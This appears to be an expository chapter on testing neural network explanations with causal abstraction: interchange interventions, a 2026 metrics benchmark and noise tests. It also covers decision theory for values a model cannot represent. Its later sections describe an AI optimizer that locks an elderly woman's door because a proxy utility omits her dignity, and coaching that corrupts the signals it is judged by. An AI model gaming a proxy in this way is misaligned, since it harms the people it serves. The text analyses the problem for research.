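The 2021 experiment used a language task called MQNLI. A network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combine words such as "every" and "not every" with negation, adjectives and adverbs. The high-level model was the program that produced the correct answers. It worked out how the matching phrases in the two sentences relate, for example whether one object is more specific than the other, and combined these relations step by step.

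Geiger and colleagues tested 14 of its intermediate variables, one at a time. In each test they marginalized all the others, which left a model with only the words, one relation and the final answer. Each test therefore used a partial map and a reduced model. But the researchers looked for a location for each relation in turn, so the relations left out of a given test were not unmapped in the sense that D is.

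BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of English text, answered 88.5 percent of the test examples correctly after further training on the task. A BiLSTM, an older type of network trained from scratch, answered 46.3 percent correctly.

For each relation and each candidate location, the researchers tried every swap among 1,000 examples. They looked for the largest group in which every swap worked in both directions. At least one swap in the group had to change the answer, because a location with no effect passes any swap that should leave the answer unchanged.

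For almost all the relations, they found such groups of significant size in BERT and much smaller ones in the BiLSTM. The swaps were also more selective than probes. Probes could detect the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location, but swapping it worked at only a few. It worked best in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective of the first sentence's object.

This is good evidence that BERT used some of these relations, but it has two limitations. The researchers found each group by running the test, so nobody can predict from its size which new sentences the map will work for. They had also taught BERT the relations by supplementing each pair of sentences in training with examples of matching phrases and the correct relation between them. Without these examples, BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5 percent. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how often a network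 develops a person's variables without being taught them.

Later work has made the search more flexible. *Distributed alignment search*, from 2023, learns a rotation of the activations and swaps only some of the new coordinates instead of a whole location, so it can separate variables that share neurons. Since 2025, researchers have focused more on whether good scores show that a network implements the mapped variables.

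### The 2026 benchmark

It is hard to tell whether a score is reliable when nobody knows the right answer. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, published in July 2026, tests the scores on ten systems with well-understood explanations.

| System | Detailed model | Coarse model |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | ideal gas law or Van der Waals equation |
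| Predators and prey | individual animals | equations for the two populations |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 randomly moving particles | heat equation |
| Heat in two dimensions | vibrating lattice | heat equation |
| Magnet | atoms with spins | rigid grid of spins |
| Transformer | network compiled from a short program | the program |
| Fly embryo | gene network in six cells | one gene's signal switches on another gene in neighbouring cells |
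| Adder | single wires | arithmetic on two-bit numbers |
| Transistor circuit | voltages | logic gates |
| MOS 6502 processor | transistors or gates | gates or machine instructions |

The researchers wrote each map by hand. They also made invalid versions, for example by replacing one logical operation in the adder with another, or by compressing the gas until the gas law no longer held. Then they compared more than thirty scores, including their own, the *causal abstraction error*. It comes in two versions. The downward version draws a human intervention j at random, and then one of the low-level interventions i that realize it:

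$$\mathrm{CAE}_{\downarrow} = \mathbb{E}_{j}\,\mathbb{E}_{i\,:\,\omega(i)=j}\; d\Big(P_H^{\mathrm{do}(j)},\ \tau\big(P_L^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\big)\Big)$$

The upward version draws the low-level intervention directly and translates it:

$$\mathrm{CAE}_{\uparrow} = \mathbb{E}_{i}\; d\Big(P_H^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))},\ \tau\big(P_L^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\big)\Big)$$

(These are the forms for probabilistic models. The coarse models in the benchmark are deterministic, so there the distance d mostly compares single outcomes.)

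The two versions are zero in the same cases, but their nonzero values can differ because they sample different interventions. In the running example, suppose the downward version draws rails and the locked door equally often for do(A = 0, S = 1). The distances are 0 and 0.28, so the average is 0.14. A violation of the abstract invariance condition therefore produces a nonzero error.

Across the benchmark, the causal scores separated valid from invalid explanations best. The error also varies sensibly with how accurate an explanation is. For a low-density gas whose volume and temperature the researchers control, the error is 0.023 for the ideal gas law and 0.014 for the more refined Van der Waals equation. As the density rises, the ideal gas law fails first, and the Van der Waals equation eventually fails too.

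Six smaller experiments each contain one carefully hidden mistake:

| Mistake in the explanation | Interchange accuracy | Causal abstraction error without noise test | With noise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a variable that scales the output | missed | missed | detected |
| It omits a backup path to the output | missed | missed | detected |
| An intermediate value is wrong, but a later step compensates | missed | detected | detected |
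| It has a chain x → m → y, but x affects m and y separately | detected | detected | detected |
| It is wrong only in states that no input produces | detected | detected | detected |
| It has x affecting m and y separately, but the system is a chain | missed | detected | detected |

The third mistake shows what interchange accuracy overlooks. The system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. If a source input with x = 5 supplies m, both give z = 13. The values of m were 10 and 15, but interchange accuracy compares only outputs. (By the same reasoning it should have caught the last mistake, since swapping m changes y in the system and not in the explanation. Why it did not is unclear.)

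These results favour the new error measure, but its inventors also designed the test. They chose the six mistakes to be undetectable without interventions, so it is no surprise that scores based on observation alone failed. They also set the thresholds for valid and invalid scores after seeing the benchmark results.

About 30 interventions were enough to expose most of the invalid explanations. Rare mistakes take more interventions to find, whatever the size of the network. If an explanation is wrong in one case out of a hundred, a tester needs about 300 random interventions for a 95 percent chance of finding an error.

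The paper also proves that the error along a chain of models is at most the sum of the errors at each step, if the distance is total variation and the tests at each level use matching interventions. Marginalizing D adds no error as long as no intervention sets D. So if L matched the whole of H with an error of 0.05, it would match the reduced human model with an error of at most 0.05.

### Overwriting the remainder with noise

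The noise test in the last column targets the remainder, the low-level variables that the map ignores. The paper calls these "unmapped", but they are different from unmapped human variables such as D. In randomly selected trials, the tester sets the mapped variables as usual and then overwrites the remainder with noise. Continuous variables receive Gaussian noise, integers change by −1, 0 or 1, and true-or-false variables get random values. The tester leaves the coarse model unchanged. If the noise changes a mapped variable, the error rises.

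The second mistake in the table needs a test like this. The explanation is a chain from X through M to Y, but the system actually computes

$$y = m \lor (a \oplus b)$$

where ⊕ is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1. The map ignores a and b, which normally have the same value, so the backup path stays silent until someone changes one of them without the other.

Passing the test is evidence that the remainder doesn't affect the mapped variables, at least under the kind of noise the tester tried. In the running example, the thermostat would probably pass. If L also records how many visitors the woman has, and visitors make her more likely to say she is content, the test would fail.

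A map that fails the noise test can still be useful, because visits can count as noise in what she says as long as no allowed intervention changes them. The noise test is stricter and requires that the remainder have no effect at all. A family that delegates decisions to an AI system may want the stricter test, because the system might well change the number of visits.

The family cannot learn anything about D from the test. The test overwrites variables of L, and L has no variable for dignity. D would not show up in the result either, because the distance compares only variables that τ computes. The family's model, the daughter's and the son's all have the same reduced model, so all three would get the same score on every trial, with or without noise. Even if the visitors cause a failure, the family still won't know whether visits protect her dignity or simply cheer her up.

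The benchmark also provides little evidence of how well the noise test works on realistic systems. According to one appendix, only the fly embryo and the adder have remainder variables to overwrite, but according to another, the adder has none. Most of the evidence for the test comes from the first two of the six small experiments, in which the researchers built in an influence for it to find.

### Maps that are too flexible

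A good score may be due to the map instead of the network. Suppose a network keeps x, y and z in three separate activations and adds them in a single step, so it never computes x + y separately. We can still describe its state with the coordinates x + y, y and z, which contain the same information. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) and take the first coordinate from its run on (4, 5, 6), the interchange changes x + y from 3 to 9 and keeps y = 2 and z = 3. This makes x equal to 7, and the network outputs 12, as though it had added x and y first. With the coordinates y + z, x and z, the same network also passes the test for an algorithm that adds y and z first.

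Both of these maps are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Most researchers use linear maps. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this restriction there is no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. They conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative unless one also assumes something about how networks encode information.

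If a partial map is too flexible, it can hide that a variable is missing. Suppose L contains the random influences that decide what the woman will say. For a safe woman in a care home, L gives C = 1 a probability of 0.62. Someone could attach the label "D = 1" to 27 of every 62 cases that lead to C = 1, and to 3 of every 38 others. The label would then have a probability of 0.3, and C = 1 would have a probability of 0.9 with the label and 0.5 without it, as in H. Similar labels exist for the other values of A and S. D would appear to have a counterpart, but the label would record only chance influences on her answer.

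*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics* offers three safeguards: clusters that don't overlap, the noise test, and interventions on several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Clusters of whole neurons rule out both maps for the adding network, since swapping all three activations gives 15 instead of 12. But they also rule out legitimate changes of coordinates, like the one that recovers two bits from a 20° rotation.

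The theorem shows only that a matching map exists. Most simple maps still fail on most networks, so if a researcher chooses a narrow class of maps before the test and then gets a high score on new inputs, the result is evidence about the network. But how narrow to make the class is a matter of judgement, and whether a human variable counts as mapped may depend on that choice.

### States the network never reaches

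An interchange intervention copies activations that the network produced in one run into another run, but the resulting combination may be new. Suppose the location for S also encodes the type of fall detector, and one type exists only in care homes. Copying the activations at that location from a care-home run with that detector into a run about a woman at home creates a state that no input would produce, and the network's output may then have little to do with its normal behaviour.

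*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that interventions often move activations outside the network's natural distribution, across a wide range of methods. Some published experiments, for example, multiply the value of a feature by up to 15. The paper proposes a change to the training objective that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones. On synthetic tasks, this change improved the results of interventions in unfamiliar situations.

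Another option is to detect such states. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score an AI system's answers, records the mean and spread of normal activations and flags any altered state that lies too far from that mean. It calls a flagged state harmful if the intervention's effect is at least 10 percent of the original difference between the outputs, and harmless otherwise. But a real cause also has a large effect, so this rule can mark correct findings as suspect. The default limit is a distance of 2. Normal activations in a space with hundreds of dimensions usually lie much further than that from their mean, so the limit would flag almost everything unless the distance is rescaled.

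Researchers disagree about whether to discount results from unnatural states. In the fifth small experiment, M can have the values 0 to 3, but the inputs produce only 0 and 2, and the explanation is wrong only at M = 1. The benchmark counts this as a mistake that a good score should detect. Someone who only wants to know how the network handles ordinary inputs could reasonably ignore the mistake. But a family that wants to predict the effects of new actions can't, because an AI system might bring about combinations that no household in its training data has had.

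The noise test has the same weakness, since random values for the remainder are often unnatural. In the fifth experiment, these values sometimes pushed the system into the unreachable region, which raised the valid explanation's error and made it harder to tell from the invalid one.

### Variables that pass separately but not together

In the 2021 experiment, each relation had its own test with the others marginalized. Passing such tests doesn't guarantee that the variables fit together. Suppose a human model has the chain

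$$P = x, \qquad Q = 2P, \qquad \text{output} = Q + 3$$

and a network computes the same quantities in a different order:

$$q = 2x, \qquad p = q/2, \qquad \text{output} = 2p + 3$$

If we copy p from another input, the output is what the human model gives for that value of P. If we copy q, the network recomputes p and the output is again correct, so both variables pass when tested separately. But the network doesn't reproduce the effect that setting P has on Q in the human model. Setting P = 1 and Q = 10 together gives 13 in the human model and 5 in the network.

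The remedy is to set several variables in the same trial and compare all the mapped variables, not only the output. Measuring the causal abstraction error involves both steps. For the family, testers would set A and S together, and also check that setting one leaves the other at the value it should have. The number of combinations grows quickly in larger models, so testers can try only a sample and may miss a mistake that affects few combinations.

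### Networks that compute a task and models of the world

The networks in the 2021 experiment computed the answer to a language task. For every pair of sentences, the researchers' program gave the correct value of each intermediate relation, so they always knew what a swap should do. The only neural network in the 2026 benchmark is a transformer that a compiler built, without training, from a program for ranking three numbers. Its map covers only the input numbers and the output ranks. The other systems are simulations of physical, biological or electronic processes.

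None of these experiments tested whether an AI system's model of the world contains a person's concepts. That would be harder to test because no program can supply the correct value of a woman's dignity for each household. Researchers would have to rely on human judgements, which might conflict or be wrong.

It would also be less clear what a swap represents. Changing the activations that carry S alters the network's later computations without making anyone safer, and those computations may use S as evidence about other variables. In the variant in which the woman's dignity also affects her safety, a network that had learned only to predict might give C = 1 a probability of 0.9 after the swap, as if she had been found to be safe, rather than the 0.82 that follows from making her safe. The researcher would see a mismatch with do(S = 1) and might look for a better location, even though the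 network represents S correctly.

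## Estimating the value of unmapped variables from mapped ones

The family's utility is U = S + 2D, and L can predict S but not D. L can still help them decide. For some choices D cancels out, and for others the family can supply their own estimate of D and combine it with L's predictions.

### When no estimate is needed

Suppose the utility is the sum of a part that depends only on mapped variables and a part that depends only on unmapped ones:

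$$U = f(M) + g(N)$$

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. If two actions give N the same distribution, the expected value of g(N) is the same for both, so f alone determines which action is better.

The family's utility has this form, with f = S and g = 2D. Suppose they are choosing between fitting grab rails and doing nothing, and neither affects the mother's dignity. Rails are better by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, whatever the probability that she keeps her dignity, and L can supply both numbers. The daughter and son disagree about how a move would affect her dignity, but this gives them no reason to disagree about rails.

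The family still has to judge for themselves that rails leave D alone, since f alone gives a locked door the same score.

With a utility of this form, a person's preferences depend only on the separate distributions of M and N, not on how they are correlated. Decision analysts call this *additive independence*. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives an example in which it fails. Someone assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. If all four combinations are equally likely, the expected utility is 2. If the person has an even chance of being both or neither, it is 2.5, although the probabilities of health and of wealth are still one half each.

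### Utility independence

A weaker condition, *utility independence*, comes from the same field, where Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, gave the standard treatment. M is utility independent of N if the person's preferences among gambles on M, with N fixed at some value, are the same whatever that value is. This is equivalent to a utility of the form

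$$U = k(N) + w(N)\,h(M), \qquad w(N) > 0$$

N may affect how much an improvement in M is worth, but it cannot turn the improvement into a loss. In the example of health and wealth, becoming healthy is worth 4 to a wealthy person and 2 to a poor one. Additive independence is the special case in which w is constant.

A product can violate even this weaker condition. Suppose the woman wants to be safe only if she keeps her dignity, and would otherwise rather not have her life prolonged:

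$$U = S\,(2D - 1)$$

A safe life with dignity has utility 1, a safe life without it −1, and an unsafe life 0. Since S and D are independent given A, the expected utility is 0.6 × P(S = 1) if she stays at home and −0.4 × P(S = 1) if she moves. Fitting rails at home raises the expected utility of staying from 0.24 to 0.6, but fitting better rails in the care home would lower the expected utility of moving. The family needs to know the distribution of D to tell whether more safety is good, even though neither measure changes that distribution.

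Even if utility independence holds, h alone may give the wrong ranking when M and N are correlated. Suppose the person in Bacchus and Grove's example is ill and has an even chance of becoming wealthy. One treatment works with probability 0.6 regardless of wealth. Another always works, but only wealthy people can afford it. The first gives a better chance of health (0.6 against 0.5) but a lower expected utility (2.3 against 2.5). Ranking by h is correct if M and N are also independent under each action, or if N has a fixed value.

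The family can check these conditions without L, because they concern only what the family wants. If M and N are each utility independent of the other, the utility must be either a sum or a slightly more complicated form, as Keeney (1975) explains in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*. With each scale running from 0 to 1, the two-variable case is

$$u = k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + (1 - k_1 - k_2)\,u_1 u_2$$

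Here $k_1$ is the value of having the best of the first variable and the worst of the other, and $k_2$ is the reverse. For the family, safety alone is worth 1/3 of the maximum and dignity alone 2/3. These add up to 1, so the last term is zero. For health and wealth, the two values add up to only 0.6, so the last term remains.

People without technical training can answer such questions. For his doctoral thesis, Keeney assessed the preferences of a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Massachusetts. The two variables were the percentage of requested blood that the hospital lacked and the percentage that expired unused. He found that, in her preferences, each variable was utility independent of the other.

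### The expected-value method

Moving to the care home changes the distribution of D, so D doesn't cancel. One way to score such an action a is to take the prediction for the mapped variables from L and the probabilities for the unmapped ones from H:

$$V(a) = \sum_{m}\sum_{n} P_L\big(m \mid \mathrm{do}(a)\big)\; P_H\big(n \mid m, \mathrm{do}(a)\big)\; U(m, n)$$

In the running example, m consists of values for S and C, and n is the value of D. If L and the reduced human model agree, the calculation for moving is:

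| Outcome after the move | Probability from L | P(D = 1) from H | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe, says she is content | 0.558 | 0.44 | 1.87 |
| safe, doesn't say so | 0.342 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| unsafe, says she is content | 0.022 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| unsafe, doesn't say so | 0.078 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

She is most likely to have dignity in the third row, because her safety cannot be what makes her content there. Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives 1.5 for moving. The same calculation gives 2.0 for staying, so she should stay. If the family left out D and counted only safety, they would be treating her dignity as worth nothing. Moving would then score 0.9 and staying 0.4, so they would move her.

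When the two models agree about the mapped variables, as they do here, the method gives the same scores as H alone, 0.9 + 2 × 0.3 and 0.4 + 2 × 0.8. L is useful when it contains information about S or C that the family lacks.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) made an earlier proposal that uses a single model. Utility depends on the hidden states of the environment model that the AI system has learned. The system weights the utility of each hidden state by the state's probability, given everything that has happened so far, and adds up the results. For a single hidden variable with two values, the sum has only two terms. The aim is to keep the system from deceiving itself, just as people who care about their dogs want an accurate picture of how the dogs are doing. But the proposal only works if the AI system's model has a variable for what the utility depends on, and L has no variable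 for dignity.

### Observed and coached contentment

The conditional probability from H includes do(a), and leaving it out can make the estimate badly wrong. Of 100 women who move to a care home, 30 keep their dignity, and about 26 of those 30 say they are content. Of the 70 who lose it, about 32 say they are content. If a woman who has moved tells her family "I am content", the probability that she has kept her dignity rises from 0.3 to about 0.445.

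Suppose someone coaches her to say it. All 100 women would say they are content, and 30 of them would have kept their dignity, so the probability that she kept hers stays at 0.3. Coaching replaces the equation for C, so her words carry no information about D. In general, a mapped variable is evidence about an unmapped one only if the action leaves the mechanism connecting them intact.

An AI system that used the observed probabilities for coached answers would overrate coaching. Moving her and coaching her would seem to score 1.82 instead of 1.5. (This assumes a probability of 0.46 for her dignity, slightly more than 0.445, because hearing the words unprompted also makes it likelier that she is safe, and coaching doesn't.)

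At home the mistake could change the choice:

| Action at home | Score with observed probabilities | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| fit rails | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| lock the door and coach her | 2.76 | 1.20 |

About 88 percent of women at home who are safe and say they are content have kept their dignity. Using that figure gives the locked door a score of 1 + 2 × 0.88 = 2.76. But when the door is locked, the probability that a woman has kept her dignity is only 0.1, so the score should be 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2.

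Treating C as coached removes only part of the error. If the family still described the action as "make her safe", H would give D a probability of 0.8, and the locked door would tie with rails at 2.6. So the action description a in the formula has to include the lock, and the family needs a view about how locks affect dignity.

### Whose probabilities to use

The expected-value method uses both the human's model and L. *The Pointers Problem* argues that the expectation has to be taken in the human's model, because the utility has no definite meaning anywhere else. This is right for D, which has no counterpart in L. But S has one, so the family gains nothing by using their own forecast of her safety if L's is better.

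L's probabilities may be wrong too. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a system's beliefs are the probabilities that follow from its internal causal model, which probably differs from the model that governs the real environment. The family should prefer L's prediction of S only if L has a good record of such predictions.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a person by a *belief function*, which assigns each observation a probability distribution over everything that might have happened, including what the person couldn't see. The person estimates an outcome's value by averaging it over this distribution. The conditional $P_H(n \mid m, \mathrm{do}(a))$ plays the same role in the expected-value method. A belief function may result from correct reasoning from accurate assumptions, but the definition doesn't require this.

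A system and a person who want the same things can still choose differently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) traces this to the assumption that an AI system can learn about the world without regard to the person's beliefs, and then infer only the person's tastes from their choices. In the running example, the daughter and the son both have the utility S + 2D but disagree about the move because they disagree about D. L has no beliefs about D, so the system can't simply rely on its own beliefs.

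The better care home shows how combining the two models can go wrong. The family thinks she has a 0.3 probability of keeping her dignity there, but the true probability is 0.7. L correctly predicts a 0.78 probability that she will say she is content if she is safe, and a 0.38 probability if she is not.

| Source of the estimate | P(D = 1) after moving | Score for moving |
|---|---|---|
| H alone | 0.30 | 1.50 |
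| L's predictions and H's conditional probabilities | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| H after correcting it to fit L | 0.70 | 2.30 |

Staying scores 2.0, so only the corrected model leads to the right choice. The expected-value method barely moves the estimate because every conditional probability in H was calculated from the mistaken 0.3. Applying the formula once is only the first step of a correction. If the family replaces 0.3 with 0.36 in H and repeats the calculation, they get 0.42, then 0.47, and eventually 0.7.

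Suppose instead that the family is right about the 0.3, but the staff of this home encourage residents to give cheerful answers, which raises the share who say they are content by 16 percentage points among both safe and unsafe residents. L's predictions are still 0.78 and 0.38, and they are still accurate. Correcting H to fit them would give D a probability of 0.7 and moving a score of 2.3, although the true score is 1.5. The family would then make the wrong choice, although they would have made the right one with their original model.

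A, S and C don't distinguish these two homes, so the family has to decide whether they are more confident in their beliefs about the home or in their beliefs about her words. The rest of L may help. If L represents what the staff say to residents, the family can ask whether anyone is coaching the residents. They can use the answer to work out which of their own beliefs to correct, although L still has no variable for dignity.

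### Probabilities inside coarse outcomes

The expected-value method keeps the unmapped variables in the utility function. The family might prefer to give the AI system a utility function that uses only the mapped variables, by stating how much they value her being safe in the care home, safe at home, and so on.

*The Logic of Decision* by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey has a rule for calculating such values. Jeffrey's theory assigns both probabilities and utilities to propositions, whereas most others assign utilities to final outcomes, as Samet and Schmeidler (2023) explain in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*. In *The Logic of Decision*, if X and Y cannot both be true, the utility of "X or Y" is the average

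$$U(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,U(X) + P(Y)\,U(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

If she moves, she is safe with dignity with probability 0.27 and safe without it with probability 0.63. These outcomes have utilities of 3 and 1, so "safe in the care home" has a utility of (0.81 + 0.63) / 0.9 = 1.6. The other values follow in the same way:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Care home | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Own home | 2.6 | 1.6 |

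With these four numbers, L can score both options correctly without a variable for dignity. Moving gives 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.5, and staying gives 0.4 × 2.6 + 0.6 × 1.6 = 2.0.

The table contains the family's beliefs about D as well as their values. If the probability of keeping her dignity in the better home is 0.7, the entry for "safe in the care home" should be 2.4. The system could learn everything about the home and still use 1.6, because it has no reason to treat a statement of values as a forecast. The weights also have to be the probabilities that would result from taking the action. Jeffrey's own theory instead treats an act as evidence. If families tended to choose care homes for women who had already lost their dignity, choosing one would count as evidence that she had lost hers, even if the move did no further harm.

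Leonard Savage describes a similar difficulty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). In his example, a man called Jones is deciding between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The value of the convertible depends on whether he gets his long vacation in a warm place, and the value of the money depends on inflation and on his family's health. Savage calls the simplified problem, in which each option has a definite outcome, a *small world*, and the full problem the grand world. An outcome in the small world is a gamble in the grand world, and its utility is the expected value of that gamble.

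Savage then asks when someone can work in the small world without going wrong. Suppose a convertible is worth 3 more to Jones than a sedan in a dry summer and 1 more in a wet one, and he thinks the two equally likely. On average it is worth 2 more. Two lotteries are on offer:

- One gives him the convertible if the summer is dry and the sedan if it is wet. It is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 more than a sedan.
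- The other gives him the convertible if the summer is wet and the sedan if it is dry. It is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 more than a sedan.

An observer who describes the prizes only as "convertible" and "sedan" will find that Jones values the first lottery's advantage three times as highly, and will infer that he gives a dry summer a probability of 0.75. Savage proves that if a small world satisfies his axioms, the averages are always valid utilities for it, but the probabilities inferred from the person's choices may differ from the person's real ones. The two sets of probabilities are certain to agree only if the difference in value between any two small-world outcomes is the same whichever small-world event occurs. Numbered tickets drawn from a drum normally meet this condition, because the numbers don't otherwise affect Jones's life.

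The result means that combining one party's utilities with another party's probabilities can give a lottery the wrong value. The observer inferred a utility difference of 2 and a probability of 0.75, which together give the first lottery the right value of 1.5. If an AI system keeps the utility difference but replaces 0.75 with the accurate weather forecast of 0.5, it values both lotteries at 1 and has no basis for preferring the one that gives Jones a convertible in dry weather.

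Savage thought there was little risk of being misled in this way. But he could find no practical test for the condition that didn't require taking the grand world "much too seriously", and he saw this as a reason for caution. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) reports that Savage also called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, though many of his successors do. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) raises a problem within small worlds. Savage's axioms support maximizing expected utility when a model includes every uncertainty, but a small world leaves some out.

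Averaging also requires a particular attitude to risk. If each coarse outcome gets the probability-weighted average utility of the finer outcomes it covers, expected utility is the same at both levels of detail, as Thoma and Weisberg (2017) explain in *Risk writ large*. This isn't true of Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted* theory, which allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. In one version, a gamble's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus each step up in utility to the next better outcome, with each step multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well.

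Thoma and Weisberg consider a gamble with equally likely outcomes of 0, 1 and 2. Its value is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. The two lower outcomes alone form a gamble worth (1/2)² = 1/4. If we merge them into a single outcome with that value, the whole gamble is worth only 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. A family that worries most about the worst case therefore needs the separate outcomes, with D in them, and can't summarize her dignity with averages like 1.6.

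### A counterpart for every state

So far H has kept D, and the family has supplied its probabilities. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a method for automatically translating an AI system's utility function into a new model when the system replaces its model of the world. De Blanc calls the situation that follows such a replacement an *ontological crisis*. For example, a system whose goal depends on the movement of atoms may adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. The same method can translate a utility from H to L.

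Both models have a finite number of hidden states. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state determines the probabilities of the sensor readings. A map φ sends each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities under this distribution. Another map, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it needn't be a true inverse, sends each old state to a distribution over new ones.

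A computer search chooses the two maps so that each model can simulate the other. Let $T^x$ contain a model's transition probabilities for action x, and R its probabilities for sensor readings, with subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. The search minimizes

$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi\big) + D\big(R_1 \,\|\, R_0\phi\big) + \sum_x D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}\big) + D\big(R_0 \,\|\, R_1\phi^{-1}\big)$$

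where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution approximates another, added up over all states. (The terms for sensor readings follow de Blanc's verbal description, since the printed formula contains an extra map in each.) The utilities play no part in the search.

De Blanc tests this on a system that models its world as a corridor of four squares and has the goal of standing at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can detect whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The corridor actually has five squares. The search matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, new square 2 with old square 2, and new square 4 with old square 3. It matches the new middle square with old squares 2 and 3 in nearly equal parts. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people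 would expect.

De Blanc points out that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. That is a fair description of the old squares, each of which returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. But the new middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28, because the old model had no such square.

The corridor is an easy test, since the sensors can detect the only thing the system values. The ghost of the woman's late husband is a harder one. Suppose that in her model the ghost is either in the house or not, that this never changes, and that no sensor can detect it. The new model has no ghost but otherwise agrees with hers, and the sensors show everything else. Both of her states, with the ghost and without, then correspond to the same new state. If φ translates that state back into "the ghost is there" with probability q, the misfit for the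 two states is

$$\log_2\frac{1}{q} + \log_2\frac{1}{1-q}$$

This is smallest at q = 1/2, however strongly she believed in the ghost, because the search counts both states equally. If the ghost's company at home was worth 4 to her, the translated utility gives her a bonus of 2 for staying, although nobody decided that she should get half.

In the better care home, the sensor terms push the probability of dignity (D) towards 0.7, because that value reproduces L's predictions of what she will say. The transition terms push it back towards 0.3, because H predicts that value after a move. The search returns a value in between, which depends on how de Blanc happened to add up the terms, not on which of the family's beliefs is more reliable. It would return the same value for the home that coaches its residents.

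De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes that others will find better ones. It solves part of the problem by handling models that describe the same thing in more or less detail, as in the corridor. But it gives every old state some counterpart, so it can't show that a variable has none. The new middle square is half old square 2 and half old square 3 because it lies between them. The ghost also gets one half, but only because the new model contains no information about it. The two cases look the same in the translated utilities. The misfit gives some warning, since the ghost adds one bit for each of her states under every action, but the search only minimizes the misfit and doesn't identify which variable caused it.

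## Choosing when the value of unmapped variables is unknown

The expected-value method needs a probability for D under each specific action. The alternative is the table with one value for each combination of mapped variables, in which "safe at home" is worth 2.6. That number is fine as a summary of what the family believes, but it causes problems when a system searches for the easiest way to achieve it.

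### What an optimizer does with the estimate

Suppose fitting rails costs the equivalent of 0.2 units of utility and a lock costs 0.05. Being safe behind a locked door is worth only 1.2 units before costs.

| Action at home | Estimate from mapped variables | Estimate minus cost | True value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| fit rails | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| lock the door | 2.6 | 2.55 | 1.15 |

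The system locks the door. It overvalues the lock by 1.4, and the woman ends up worse off than if it had done nothing. The size of the saving hardly matters, because rails and the lock have the same estimate and the system would choose the lock to save even a penny.

A more careful average doesn't help. With the earlier mix of three homes with rails to every one with a locked door, "safe at home" is worth 2.25 on average. Both methods get that same value, so the system still takes the cheaper one. A longer search makes this worse because the system finds more ways to make her safe and chooses among them without regard to D.

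### Losses that no mapped variable shows

In the running example, L at least predicts that women behind locked doors say less often that they are content. The strength of this warning depends on how much dignity affects what they say. If dignity raised the probability of C = 1 by 0.04 instead of 0.4, the difference between rails and the lock would shrink from 0.28 to 0.028. Detecting it would take over a hundred times as many households, even though the loss of utility would still be 1.4.

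In the extreme case, the woman never talks about how she feels. Theorem 9 of Rubenstein and colleagues then covers the removal of D, and L can match the reduced human model both with rails and with the lock. If the family changed the utility from S + 2D to S + 200D, the loss would rise from 1.4 to 140, but every test of the map would give the same result. A perfect score on these tests is therefore no evidence that the mapped variables are enough to choose by.

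### Utilities that omit attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when losses like the locked door are inevitable. In their model, the state of the world is a list of numbers called attributes, each with a lower bound, and the person wants more of every attribute. A cost function increases in every attribute, and only states with a cost of at most zero are feasible. Once the cost reaches zero, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another.

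The person gives a robot a *proxy utility* that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world, step by step through feasible states, until the proxy approaches its highest possible value. The person's utility and the proxy are both continuous and increase in every attribute they include. The model assumes nothing else about the robot, so it applies whether or not the robot has variables for the attributes the proxy omits.

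The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lower bound. If one were above its lower bound, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

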